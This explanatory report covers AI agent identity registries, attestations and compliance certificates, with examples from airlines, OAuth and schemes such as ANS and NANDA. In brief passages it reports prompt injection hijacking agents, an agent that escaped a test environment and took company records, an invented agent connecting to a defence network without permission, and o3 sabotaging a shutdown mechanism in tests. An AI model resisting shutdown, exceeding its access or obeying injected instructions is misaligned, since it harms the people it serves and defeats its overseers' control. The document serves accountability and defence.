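# Registries and attestation schemes for AI agents: identity, proof and certification

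## What are agent registries and attestations, and why do people want them?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as sending requests, filling in forms or paying. Agent registries, attestations and compliance certificates let strangers learn something about an agent before they deal with it. A registry is an authoritative record that links an agent's identifier to facts such as its owner, its cryptographic keys and its current status. An attestation is a signed claim about an agent that an outsider can check without relying on what the agent says about itself. A compliance certificate is a signed statement that a system meets some standard. Most of the technology comes from the web, where browsers have checked websites' certificates since the 1990s.

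### An agent at an airline's website

Suppose a traveller tells a shopping agent to buy a return ticket from Chicago to Lisbon by Friday for no more than $900. The agent opens an airline's website. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The company that runs the agent is its operator, and a different company may have developed the model it uses. The airline is the relying party, which must decide whether to deal with the agent.

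| The airline's question | Evidence that would answer it | Kind of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | A signature that matches a key in a register of agents | Identity registry |
| Who sent it? | A record that ties the key to a person or company | Identity registry |
| What may it do? | A signed grant from the traveller, with a spending limit and an end date | Attestation |
| What does it run? | A signed measurement of the software, ideally from the hardware itself | Attestation |
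| Has anyone tested it? | A signed and dated statement from whoever ran the tests | Compliance certificate |

Real airlines already face this. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots among the agents that consumers use for shopping. United responded on 11 November in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). It argued that customers who share their passwords with an agent expose sensitive information, and that the agent may buy things or spend miles by mistake. Check-in also requires a human to confirm that the bags hold no explosives. Southern (2026), in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, reports that United's new terms require written permission for AI agents but still let search engines index its public pages.

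Enforcing such a rule requires telling agents from customers, which is often impossible. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, that some agents run in cloud browsers and sign their requests, while others work inside the customer's own browser or phone. The airline may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals from an agent of the second kind as from the customer. The first question in the table can therefore be answered reliably only when the operator chooses to declare the agent. A registry can confirm that a registered agent is present, but it can't rule out an unregistered one.

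### Three kinds of scheme

ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents on blockchains, includes a working identity registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how the registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that declares the agent's identity and capabilities. The paper compares this file to a passport, although the holder fills it in. Two companion registries collect feedback from clients and the results of independent checks.

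Attestations make narrower claims. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees the codes that identify companies in financial transactions, wants to extend its signed company credentials to agents. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports that these credentials would cover who sent an agent, what it can do and for how long. Remote attestation covers software instead, with a chip signing a measurement of the code it has loaded.

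*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft design for compliance certificates. A bank would state that a particular deployment works reliably at a specified level of autonomy, in a specified setting, and for specified types of action and controls. The statement would lapse after a set period or when something material changed, such as the model. At the lowest level of assurance, the bank would only compile its own evidence. At the next level, it would test the deployment in its own environment, and at the top level an independent assessor would run the same tests.

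A registry is also easy to confuse with a search directory. A registry verifies records about agents, while a directory helps people find agents that do a certain job. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) separates the two. Its registry validates an application and binds the agent's identity to a public key, a software version and credentials. Its "resolver" copies those records into an index and searches them by capability. A marketplace also brokers deals, so its operator has a commercial interest in which agents appear first. One company may run all three, in which case a listing can look like an endorsement.

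### Keys, signatures, certificates and credentials

All of these schemes depend on digital signatures, which require a pair of keys. A key is essentially a very large number. Software generates a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. It is easy to compute the public key from the private key but impractical to do the reverse.

To sign a message, the agent's software feeds the message and the private key into a signing function, which returns a short string called the signature. The airline feeds the message, the signature and the public key into a checking function, which returns yes only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes $900 to $9,000 on the way, the check fails. Working systems also sign the time or a one-time number, so that nobody can record a valid request and reuse it. The private key never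 leaves its owner, whereas anyone who uses a password has to hand it over, a difference that matters for United's complaint about shared passwords.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across company boundaries, uses a simple version of the method. Each agent's identifier is a hash of its public key (a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the key), so nobody can choose an identifier at will. In a simulation without defences, an attacker with no credentials failed only 20% of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. When the system required a signature, the attacker failed every time. The rules nearly guarantee that result, since an attacker without a key cannot sign, but one who obtains a key is harder to stop.

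A valid signature doesn't show whose key made it. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain key belongs to a certain name. The airline may never have heard of the issuer either, so its software follows a chain of certificates. An intermediate authority signs the operator's certificate, and a root authority, whose public key the software already holds, signs the intermediate's. The software checks each signature with the key from the next certificate up, and checks that no certificate has expired or been revoked (withdrawn before its expiry date). If every check passes, the airline accepts the key as the operator's. This process is only as reliable as the issuers, and the web's certificate authorities have sometimes vouched for the wrong party.

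Certificates of this sort mostly attach names to keys. A verifiable credential is a more flexible format, a signed set of claims that its holder can present to anyone who trusts the issuer. For example, the traveller's bank could issue the agent a credential, valid until Friday, to spend up to $900 on one return ticket. The airline can check the bank's signature and the date without calling the bank. It must also check that the agent presenting the credential is the rightful holder, since a thief could otherwise use a copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore requires an agent that claims to carry out a transaction to sign with the private key bound to its identifier.

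### Who is this, and may it do this?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether they may do what they ask. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, stresses that doing one does not accomplish the other. Knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to grant it, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning which person gave it.

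The shopping agent may sign correctly with the key of a well-known operator and then ask the airline to cancel the traveller's other bookings, which the $900 grant does not cover. Conversely, an agent with a valid spending credential could be allowed to hold a seat before the airline learns the passenger's name, which it needs only for the ticket.

Akamai, which delivers and protects traffic for large websites, classifies bot requests with valid signatures as coming from validated bots. The website's owner then decides separately whether to allow, challenge, delay or block each request, so an agent could prove its identity to United beyond doubt and still be refused.

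### Where the idea came from

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out the idea in detail in *IDs for AI Systems*, building on preliminary discussions in two earlier papers. They modelled the ID on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. An AI system's ID would contain an identifier for one instance and a set of attributes. An instance is roughly a single chat session with a single user, though instances become hard to count once agents copy themselves and start others. For a first version, they suggested that companies running AI systems include three attributes in the ID, namely a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

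They described three uses. In one, an agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums, the forums report its ID, and the company running it investigates and shuts it down. In another, a trusted third party checks an agent's interaction history for prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks an agent's instructions) and adds a certification to the ID if it finds none. In the third, an agent runs a phone scam through sub-agents it started with several different providers, and investigators follow the linked IDs back to the first agent and its user. They noted that an ID might only save time in this last case, since police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, and that a scammer could run agents privately with no ID. They recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and thought services should slow down agents without IDs instead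 of shutting them out.

Since then, companies have begun checking signed agent traffic, and developers have put open agent registries on public blockchains. Yet *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from enrolment to accountability. It also reported that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and that many of the rest let agents use shared keys or a human's login.

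### Why people want them

Liability is probably the strongest motive. An agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. If it overspends, buys something its principal ruled out or leaks a confidential document, someone must work out which people and companies were involved and what authority each had given. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes an identifier that shows an agent took part from a registration that also names the legal person answerable for it. That name need not be public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a legal claim requires, much as internet providers disclose customers' details in criminal investigations.

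The same paper gives fraud as a reason to identify agents. Anonymous agents make it easy to carry out Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many false identities to distort a system. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating synthetic music and streaming it through multiple fake accounts. Tying each account to a verified person would have made that scheme harder, but it would also have required honest listeners to hand over more information.

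When something goes wrong, a website can block an agent's access token or internet address, but the agent may keep operating elsewhere. A shared identifier would let several services report the same agent to the same operator. The need grows as agents begin to interact with unfamiliar parties. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn of failures between organisations' agents that no single organisation's controls can address, and list agent identity standards among the things still missing. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that federal agencies also lack a unified system for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

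Operators also want a way past defences that treat all automated traffic as hostile, and a recognised identity might provide one. Raj Ananthanpillai, who heads the identity verification company Trua, told Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, that blocking "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens. He has a product to sell, but websites have commercial interests too. Flanagan notes that an agent threatens some business models if it compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or upgrade offer. Websites that can recognise agents can serve them better, but can also steer or exclude them.

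The information needed depends on the motive. A court needs a legal name. A website flooded with malformed requests needs a stable identifier and someone to contact, and an airline selling a cheap ticket may need little beyond proof that the payment is valid. A scheme built for the court would collect far more about the traveller than the airline needs.

### The main doubt

Verifying an agent's identity does not establish that it can be trusted. The traveller's agent may come from a reputable operator and still follow a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. Its signature would remain valid because its private key still works. Otsuka and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues asked how a recipient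 could know that an ID was unaltered, came from its stated author and belonged to the right instance. They left it to others to determine whether the author deserved trust and whether the ID's attributes were accurate.

A certificate of good conduct may not help if its issuer is careless. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but often carried out none of the checks it advertised. They cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. The likely reason is adverse selection, since dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted.

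The argument for registries is that naming an agent's operator makes it possible to hold the operator responsible. An operator that a customer can sue, or that airlines can collectively refuse to deal with, has a reason to supervise its agents. This benefit is real, but it depends on the operator having something to lose and being unable to return easily under another name. A registry also doesn't help when an agent uses a customer's ordinary login. Loosemore would therefore have services limit the action itself, whoever appears to be asking, with a spending cap, a new confirmation from the customer before anything irreversible, a receipt and a way to undo the purchase.

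## What exactly does an agent's ID identify?

A website that wants to refuse a misbehaving agent, or sue whoever is responsible for it, has to know what the agent's ID refers to. The ID of the traveller's shopping agent could refer to the version of the model it uses, the product that contains the model, the company that sells the product, the instructions and tools the company chose, the copy of the software that is running, the machine it runs on, the task it is working on, or the traveller it is working for.

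### Six things an ID can name

| The ID names | What stays the same | If the agent copies itself | If it starts subagents | If it changes model | If it gains memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model version | The trained model | Copies share the ID | Subagents share it only if they use the same model | The ID changes | No effect, though behaviour may change |
| A software product | The maker and product name | Copies share the ID | Subagents share it if they run inside the product | The ID hides the change | No effect |
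| A configured deployment | Instructions, tools and settings | Copies share the ID | Subagents with other instructions or tools need their own | The ID should change if it covers the model | Unclear whether memory counts as a setting |
| One running copy | One process, from start to stop | Each copy needs its own | Each subagent needs its own | The ID survives, but any model listed with it is out of date | Memory can pass to a new copy with a new ID |
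| A task session | One user's task and its history | Each branch needs its own, with a link back | Subagents need their own, or share the session's | As for a running copy | Memory can outlast the session and its ID |
| The principal | The person or organisation | Copies share the ID | Subagents share it if a record links them to the principal | No effect | No effect |

A model version is easy to define by a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The hash stays the same until someone retrains the model. But every agent that uses the model has the same hash, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* treats it as an attribute and requires a separate identifier unique to each agent. A product name is less precise than a hash because a company can change the model behind it. Chan and colleagues noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the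 system card.

A configured deployment is closer to what a customer would call an agent. Otsuka and colleagues define such a deployment by its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its persona and the tools it may use. Thousands of copies of one configuration may run at once. Giving each running copy its own ID distinguishes the copies by machine and cloud account, but each ID lasts only as long as its process.

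A session can outlast the copy of the model that runs it. Chan and colleagues proposed an identifier with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. A saved chat would keep its ID when a user reopens it, since past incidents may help explain its behaviour. If the user regenerates an answer and continues both versions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. Fine-tuning the model would change the system part. A user could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new chat. Memory can cause a similar problem even when nobody is trying to evade the scheme, since an agent may act on an instruction it stored weeks earlier in a session with a different ID.

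Outsiders cannot easily tell when an agent's model has changed. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft internet standard, would require a new signed statement whenever a platform changes an agent's main model, but the server that receives these statements cannot tell whether the platform has complied. The draft also lets the agent send individual operations to other models without a new statement, so even an accurate record may not name the model that took a particular action.

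Designers also disagree about whether to base an agent's ID on its key. The Agent Trust Infrastructure proposal computes each agent's identifier from its public key. McGuinness forbids this because platforms routinely replace keys, and each replacement would give the same agent a new identifier that isn't linked to its existing records.

An agent's ID can identify its principal, the person it acts for, who stays the same when the agent changes. Estonia has chosen this approach and identifies an agent as a person's machine delegate. But a person's ID cannot distinguish between two of that person's agents. The link between person and agent also weakens when the agent keeps working after the session in which the person authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to set a policy on whether such an agent's credentials expire,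 transfer or need new approval.

Some designs combine several levels. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a single token with separate entries for the agent's type, model, version, provider and instance. A website can then choose the level it needs, as long as the token's issuer fills in each entry honestly.

### A piece of software or one copy of it?

This ambiguity is older than AI agents. The OAuth standard lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Each app has a client identifier, and developers have long disagreed about what it identifies. Richer (2010) proposed an extension to distinguish copies of the same client when one person had authorised several.

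The disagreement resurfaced in 2013, when the OAuth working group was designing a way for apps to register automatically. In an email thread (Hunt, 2013, *Charter*), Justin Richer argued that a client is one copy of a piece of code, as identified by one server. Phil Hunt replied that copies had previously shared an identifier, and that if each had its own, administrators would be unable to tell that they were the same app, and so unable to cut them all off. Mike Jones thought that the standard had no concept of a client instance, and that the group should take up the idea separately if it wanted one.

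An AI agent platform usually registers one client identifier and runs a separate agent for each user or task, so a website can identify only the platform. If one agent misbehaves, the website may have to block all of them. Hunt feared the opposite problem, that servers would receive requests from many copies and be unable to identify the product. McGuinness proposes adding an identifier for each agent instance, which stays the same for as long as the instance exists.

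The question came up again in November 2026 at IETF 127, a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The OAuth group held a joint session with a group that works on identifiers for running software. Flanagan reports that they discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers, and says people in the field have "not always been terribly precise" about software and its instances. For example, she asks what a service needs to know when it deals with a subagent that an agent has created for part of a task.

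No standard yet defines what an agent's ID identifies. McGuinness's proposal is an individual draft that expires in January 2027. It builds on *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), which a newer draft has already replaced.

### Authority without identity

A service often needs no identity because, as Flanagan pointed out, an agent can prove its authority without revealing who granted it. Many OAuth tokens already work this way. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares a bearer token to cash, since anyone who holds it, including a thief, can use it. Tying the token to a key makes theft harder without requiring a name.

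Accepting a token without identifying the agent works best when the token limits the damage its holder can do. A token that only allows an agent to hold one airline seat can do little harm in anyone's hands. A token that gives full access to a traveller's account is more dangerous, and if someone misuses it, the airline will want to know who did. Authority may be enough to decide whether to accept a request, but investigating misuse afterwards usually requires a record that leads to an agent and its principal.

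### Thin and thick identity

How precise an agent's ID record should be depends partly on whom the law intends to hold responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must tie transactions to identifiable customers. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Giving every running copy a serial number would not establish thick identity, because several copies may pursue the same goal and a single copy's goals may change.

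Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is necessary but not enough. The human behind an agent may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a solvent and careful principal cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes, and trying to do so would defeat the purpose of delegating. They compare this to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be held liable if one of its employees went on a killing spree. Wal-Mart should pay if it ordered or carelessly allowed the killings, but the employee knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself, so the law needs a way to deter him too. They think the same holds for AI agents, which pursue goals and respond to incentives whether or not they are conscious.

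Deterrence has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people blame Anna for whatever either twin does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing either alone is useless and the law must punish both. So the law has to count agents by their goals, which it can only infer from behaviour. They concede that two copies of an AI may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

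Other legal scholars think human liability suffices. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who says the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*" when AI systems cause harm. They also cite Maarten Herbosch, who doubts the case for treating agents as legal persons because they still need constant human consultation, and Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who would leave responsibility with people and the companies that deploy agents. Herbosch's reason is much weaker now that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but the view that human liability suffices doesn't depend on it.

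The Wal-Mart comparison leaves out differences between employees and AI agents. An employee has savings and freedom to lose, while an agent ordinarily owns nothing. Its operator can switch it off and its developer can retrain the model, without a court having to decide how many agents there were. The law could also make operators or developers pay for harm even when they took reasonable care. They would then have a reason to choose safer agents, limit what agents can spend, or do a risky job some other way, without having to predict each of an agent's decisions.

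Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case when no solvent person or company can be made to pay. But a fine cannot deter an agent that has nothing to lose, so they would let AI-run companies, called algorithmic corporations, hold assets. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that they would never run again. This suggests that some models respond to threats in a prompt, but it doesn't show that a court judgment months later would deter an agent, particularly one that stopped running after an hour.

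For most harms today, holding humans liable is probably enough if investigators can find the human behind the agent. Even thin identity, which links an agent's actions to its human principal, is hard to establish, because someone has to tell the running copies apart to avoid blaming one agent's principal for what another agent did.

### Seventeen subagents and one culprit

Arbel and colleagues open with an invented story set in 2030, in which a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' models. One of the agents connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection.

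Suppose a shopping agent starts 17 subagents to look for fares, ten on vendor A's model and seven on vendor B's. It gives three of vendor B's subagents a tool for holding seats. One of the three places unpaid holds on 40 of an airline's seats and keeps renewing them, so the airline loses the sales. An investigator starts from the airline's logs, which contain only one type of ID.

| ID in the logs | What the investigator learns | Suspects among the 17 |
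|---|---|---|
| Model version | The subagent used vendor B's model | 7 |
| Software product | It came from this shopping platform | 17 |
| Configured deployment | It had the instructions and tools for holding seats | 3 |
| Running copy | Exactly which subagent placed the holds | 1 |
| Task session, shared with the main agent | It was working on this ticket search | 17 |
| Principal | It was acting for this traveller | 17 |

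The last column counts only this traveller's subagents. An ID for the model or the product would also match other customers' agents, and the traveller's ID would match any other agents the traveller uses. Only the ID of the running copy identifies the subagent responsible, but it may be a random string, so the investigator also needs to know who issued it and which agent started the subagent.

McGuinness's draft would record that link. A subagent that needs its own access token would have to present evidence of its own identity, and the token would also list the agent that started it. A compromised agent therefore couldn't conceal its role by acting through subagents. The record is less certain if vendor B's subagents run on a different platform, because it then depends on what the two platforms have agreed. The record also fails if a platform gives all seven the same ID, which the airline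 might not notice.

After finding the subagent, the investigator still has to work out what went wrong. The main agent may have told it to keep as many seats available as possible, a malicious web page may have hijacked it, or vendor B's model may be prone to this behaviour. The ID of the running copy helps the investigator find the right logs, which may show whether either of the first two happened. The model's ID is more useful for checking the third, because it can link the case to similar incidents on other platforms.

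The cause also affects what the airline should block. If a web page hijacked one subagent, blocking that subagent may be enough. But if the main agent ordered the holds, it can start an eighteenth subagent with the same instructions, so the airline would need to block the whole session.

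## How does an agent get into a registry, and what is checked on entry?

On 30 October 2026, an AI agent took many records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a maker of login software. WorkOS could not find the agent's owner, according to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* (2026). The agent had escaped from a security researcher's test environment, and WorkOS learned whose it was only because the researcher read the company's first notice and wrote in. A registry might have shortened the search if the researcher had registered the agent and the agent had presented its ID. The checks the registry made before adding the record would then have determined what WorkOS could learn from it.

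A company's internal directory needs few checks, because the company already knows who builds its agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Entra Agent ID automatically lists agents that employees build with certain Microsoft tools. A public registry, which takes applications from strangers, usually checks that the applicant controls something, such as a domain name, an account or a cryptographic key, and accepts most other information without verifying it.

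### Agent2Agent: a card on the agent's own website

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google developed to let agents from different companies work together, doesn't require a central registry. The agent's operator publishes an agent card at a standard location on its own website. The card is a file of about a kilobyte or less that lists the agent's skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. Nobody has to approve the card, and the operator can withdraw it by deleting the file.

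Other agents fetch the card over an encrypted connection, and the website's certificate shows which domain the card came from. But the operator fills in the card, as with ERC-8004's registration file, so the card can list skills the agent lacks.

The website's certificate protects only the original download. If a catalogue republishes the card, the catalogue's owner could alter it. The protocol therefore lets operators add a digital signature to the card, so readers can detect any later change wherever the copy is stored. The signature is optional, and an operator can sign a false card. The reader also needs some reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the operator.

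A card describes the agent that receives requests. If the airline ran an A2A booking agent, the traveller's shopping agent could use the card to find it and confirm that it belonged to the airline's domain. The airline would learn nothing about the shopping agent from the card. In A2A, the agent that sends a request proves its identity with credentials it has obtained outside the protocol.

### The MCP registry: control of a name

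The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI models to outside tools and data through programs called MCP servers. Its official registry lists these servers, not the agents that use them. An airline could publish a server for searching its flights, and developers of shopping agents could find it in the registry.

The main check concerns the server's name. In the process that Singh and colleagues describe, a publisher first logs in with an account at GitHub, a site where developers share code. Names under a company's domain begin with the domain written backwards, so Microsoft's start with "com.microsoft". To use such a name, the publisher must also add a text record to the domain's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. Only someone who controls the domain can add this record.

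The registry then stores a short file that describes the server and its version. It doesn't store the code, and leaves code security to the sites that distribute it, such as npm and Docker Hub. A publisher who passes the name check could therefore list a server that steals data, but the check does stop a stranger from publishing that server under the airline's name.

Anyone can read the registry without logging in, but most people see its contents through apps that keep their own copies. If the registry removes a malicious server, an app may keep showing it until the app updates its copy.

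### The Agent Name Service: a domain and a certificate

The Agent Name Service (ANS) puts a registration authority between the applicant and the registry. In the original design, described in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), the authority checks the application and the applicant's legal identity, obtains a certificate for the agent and stores both in the registry. The agent must renew its registration periodically.

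The original names, such as `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`, contained the protocol, agent, capability, company and version, followed by a label that the company chose. HIPAA is the main US health privacy law, so this label could make an agent look compliant whether or not anyone had audited it. Someone also has to decide who may use the name AcmeCorp. Huang and colleagues suggested that this might require a body like ICANN, which oversees domain names.

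*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using domain names, whose ownership is already settled. Each name consists of a version number and a domain, and the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain.

Huang and colleagues also wanted to test what agents can do. If an agent claimed to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the registry would send it a text with a known answer. A wrong answer could lead to more tests or to revocation. But one answer is weak evidence of an agent's accuracy. A shopping agent would also be harder to test, because a realistic test would mean buying something, such as a ticket.

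GoDaddy, which sells domain names, already runs a searchable registry based on ANS. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS with the support of 11 organisations, which CircleID says include Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. Their support isn't evidence that many agents have registered. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still describes the published specifications as drafts. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found mock cryptography in the reference implementation, the sample code meant to show others how to build the system.

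ANS has several rivals that also use DNS. DNS-AID needs no central registry because domain owners publish their agents' details directly in DNS, according to Help Net Security's *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*. With DNSid, the owner publishes a single signed record under the agent's domain. In July 2026, the IETF held a special session on finding agents, but it had not formed a working group by September, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*.

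### Registering the shopping agent

Suppose the company that runs the traveller's shopping agent owns example.com and registers the agent with GoDaddy. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists five steps.

1. The company submits a description of the agent along with certificate signing requests. Each request contains a public key and a signature made with the matching private key, which proves that the company holds the private key.
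2. GoDaddy checks that the company controls the domain. The check is automatic if GoDaddy manages the domain. Otherwise, the company must publish a value that GoDaddy supplies in the domain's DNS records.
3. The company receives two certificates. The server certificate secures connections to the agent's address, and the identity certificate binds a key to the agent's ANS name.
4. GoDaddy or the company adds DNS records for the agent.
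5. GoDaddy enters the registration in a transparency log, a record designed to expose any later tampering, and the agent becomes active.

A simplified version of the resulting record might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `ans://v1.0.0.fares.example.com` | The version and domain below |
| Domain | fares.example.com | The company, after GoDaddy confirms control |
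| Version | 1.0.0 | The company's choice |
| Description | Finds and books flights | The company's own words |
| Protocol | A2A | The company's statement |
| Identity certificate | The agent's name and public key | The certificate issuer |
| Status | Active since 1 December 2026 | The transparency log |

When the agent presents its identity certificate, the airline can check it and look up the agent's status. The airline then knows that whoever controlled fares.example.com on 1 December registered this key. It doesn't know the company's legal name, which GoDaddy doesn't check in any of its five steps, or who the traveller is. The record covers one version of a product, which many customers may use at once. If a subagent blocked 40 of the airline's seats, the airline could use this record to find the shopping platform but not the subagent.

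The company also decides when to change the version number. None of the five steps involves inspecting the code, so the company could switch to another model and keep calling the agent version 1.0.0. However, CIO Dive reported in June 2026 that ANS would let people verify whether an agent's code remained unchanged.

In the original design, the authority can remove an agent from the registry or revoke its certificate, for example after someone steals its private key. Version 2 records changes to a registration's status in the log. The authority doesn't evaluate how agents behave, so an agent that repeatedly causes problems for airlines can stay registered. Under Agent Name Service, each application decides what an agent may do.

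### NANDA: a short index and a longer description

NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) stores little about each agent in its index, which several organisations can host. Singh and colleagues, who include some of NANDA's designers, describe a signed record of at most 120 bytes that links an agent's identifier to fuller information stored elsewhere. The signature takes up 64 bytes, leaving at most 56 for everything else, including up to three web addresses.

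The fuller description, called AgentFacts, covers the agent's capabilities, addresses and login methods. The operator can host this file itself and update it without changing the index. Anyone looking for the agent first finds its index record, then follows a link to the AgentFacts. An optional private link helps hide who is looking up the agent.

AgentFacts are verifiable credentials, so an outside party can sign a particular claim. If an auditor had tested the shopping agent's bookings, the airline could see that the auditor, not just the operator, vouched for the result.

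These credentials often last less than five minutes, and an issuer can cancel one sooner through an online status list, so a false or outdated claim can disappear quickly. But issuers have to keep renewing credentials for honest agents, and those agents could lose them within minutes if an issuer's servers failed.

An agent may need much less proof to enter the index itself. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes a version that lets users log in with a Google account and lets owners control and delete their entries. A Google login can show that the same account has returned, but not which company is behind it. *TessIndex* (2026), a competing proposal, criticises NANDA for not fully defining a record that ties an agent to its owner.

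### Drake's proposal for one global registry

Christopher Drake, who runs the identity company 1id.com, wants a single worldwide registry whose records never expire. His *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) divides the work much as the domain name system does. A governance authority would set the rules and accredit the other organisations. One registry operator would keep the database, and competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their credentials. An agent could change registrars and keep its identifier.

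An earlier version, which Drake published in April, allowed several registry operators and let companies run their own sections of the registry. The October version allows only one operator, because otherwise an applicant could use the same security chip to get a new identity from each registry.

To enrol, an agent must prove to a registrar that it controls a private key. The method of proof and any further checks depend on where the key is kept. At the two highest levels, the key is in a physical security chip or token that its manufacturer has certified. The registrar verifies the manufacturer's evidence, and the operator rejects the application if the device already backs another identity. A key protected by a cloud provider qualifies only for a middle level, because the provider can create more such keys at will.

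The lowest level, called "declared", is for software without hardware keys. The agent only has to prove that it holds an ordinary private key. The registry refuses to enrol the same key twice, but anyone can generate another in a fraction of a second. Registrars may limit how many agents an applicant enrols, though the limits would differ between registrars.

The record contains the agent's identifier, enrolment date, status, registrar and key history. Drake forbids the registry from adding the operator's contact details or the agent's capabilities, certifications or reputation, which other services would have to supply. The airline could therefore recognise an agent that visited last week, but would need another source to find out who ran it.

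Each agent identifier contains 20 random consonants, as in `id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg`, so that nobody registers thousands of agents hoping to get an attractive name. Registrars can sell memorable names separately.

Nobody can delete an entry, even after an agent declares that it has stopped operating, and no other agent can ever use its identifier. Drake argues that domain names are unsuitable for lasting identity because they expire and pass to new owners. ANS has this weakness. If the shopping company let example.com lapse, a fraudster could buy the domain and register an agent at an address that airlines already trusted.

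Permanent records also cause problems. An agent that loses its only enrolled device can never regain control of its identity, and if a registrar enrols a chip by mistake, that chip cannot be used for any other identity. Permanence offers little protection at the declared level, where the operator of a badly behaved agent can generate a new key and start again with a clean record.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and it has no standing at the IETF because no working group has adopted it. The same is true of version 2 of ANS. Drake's governance authority does not exist yet. His company runs a trial registrar and a draft registry, which can create and check agent records but cannot yet process later changes such as transfers. The two services listed as accepting its credentials, an email service and a chat platform, also belong to Drake.

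### Which fields does anyone verify?

The table shows what each registry checks on entry, based on GoDaddy's registration process for ANS and the 2025 descriptions of the MCP registry and NANDA. None of these registries checks which model an agent uses or which customer it is working for.

| Registry | Verified on entry | Declared by the registrant |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Nothing, though readers can check the domain and any signature | Skills, address and login methods |
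| MCP registry | GitHub account, and control of the domain if the name uses one | Version, and what the server does |
| ANS | Control of the domain and possession of the private keys | Version, description and protocol |
| NANDA index | Google account, where the index uses that login | Everything in the AgentFacts that no outside issuer has signed |
| Drake, physical chip or token | Possession of the key, the manufacturer's evidence, and that the device backs no other identity | Optional memorable name |
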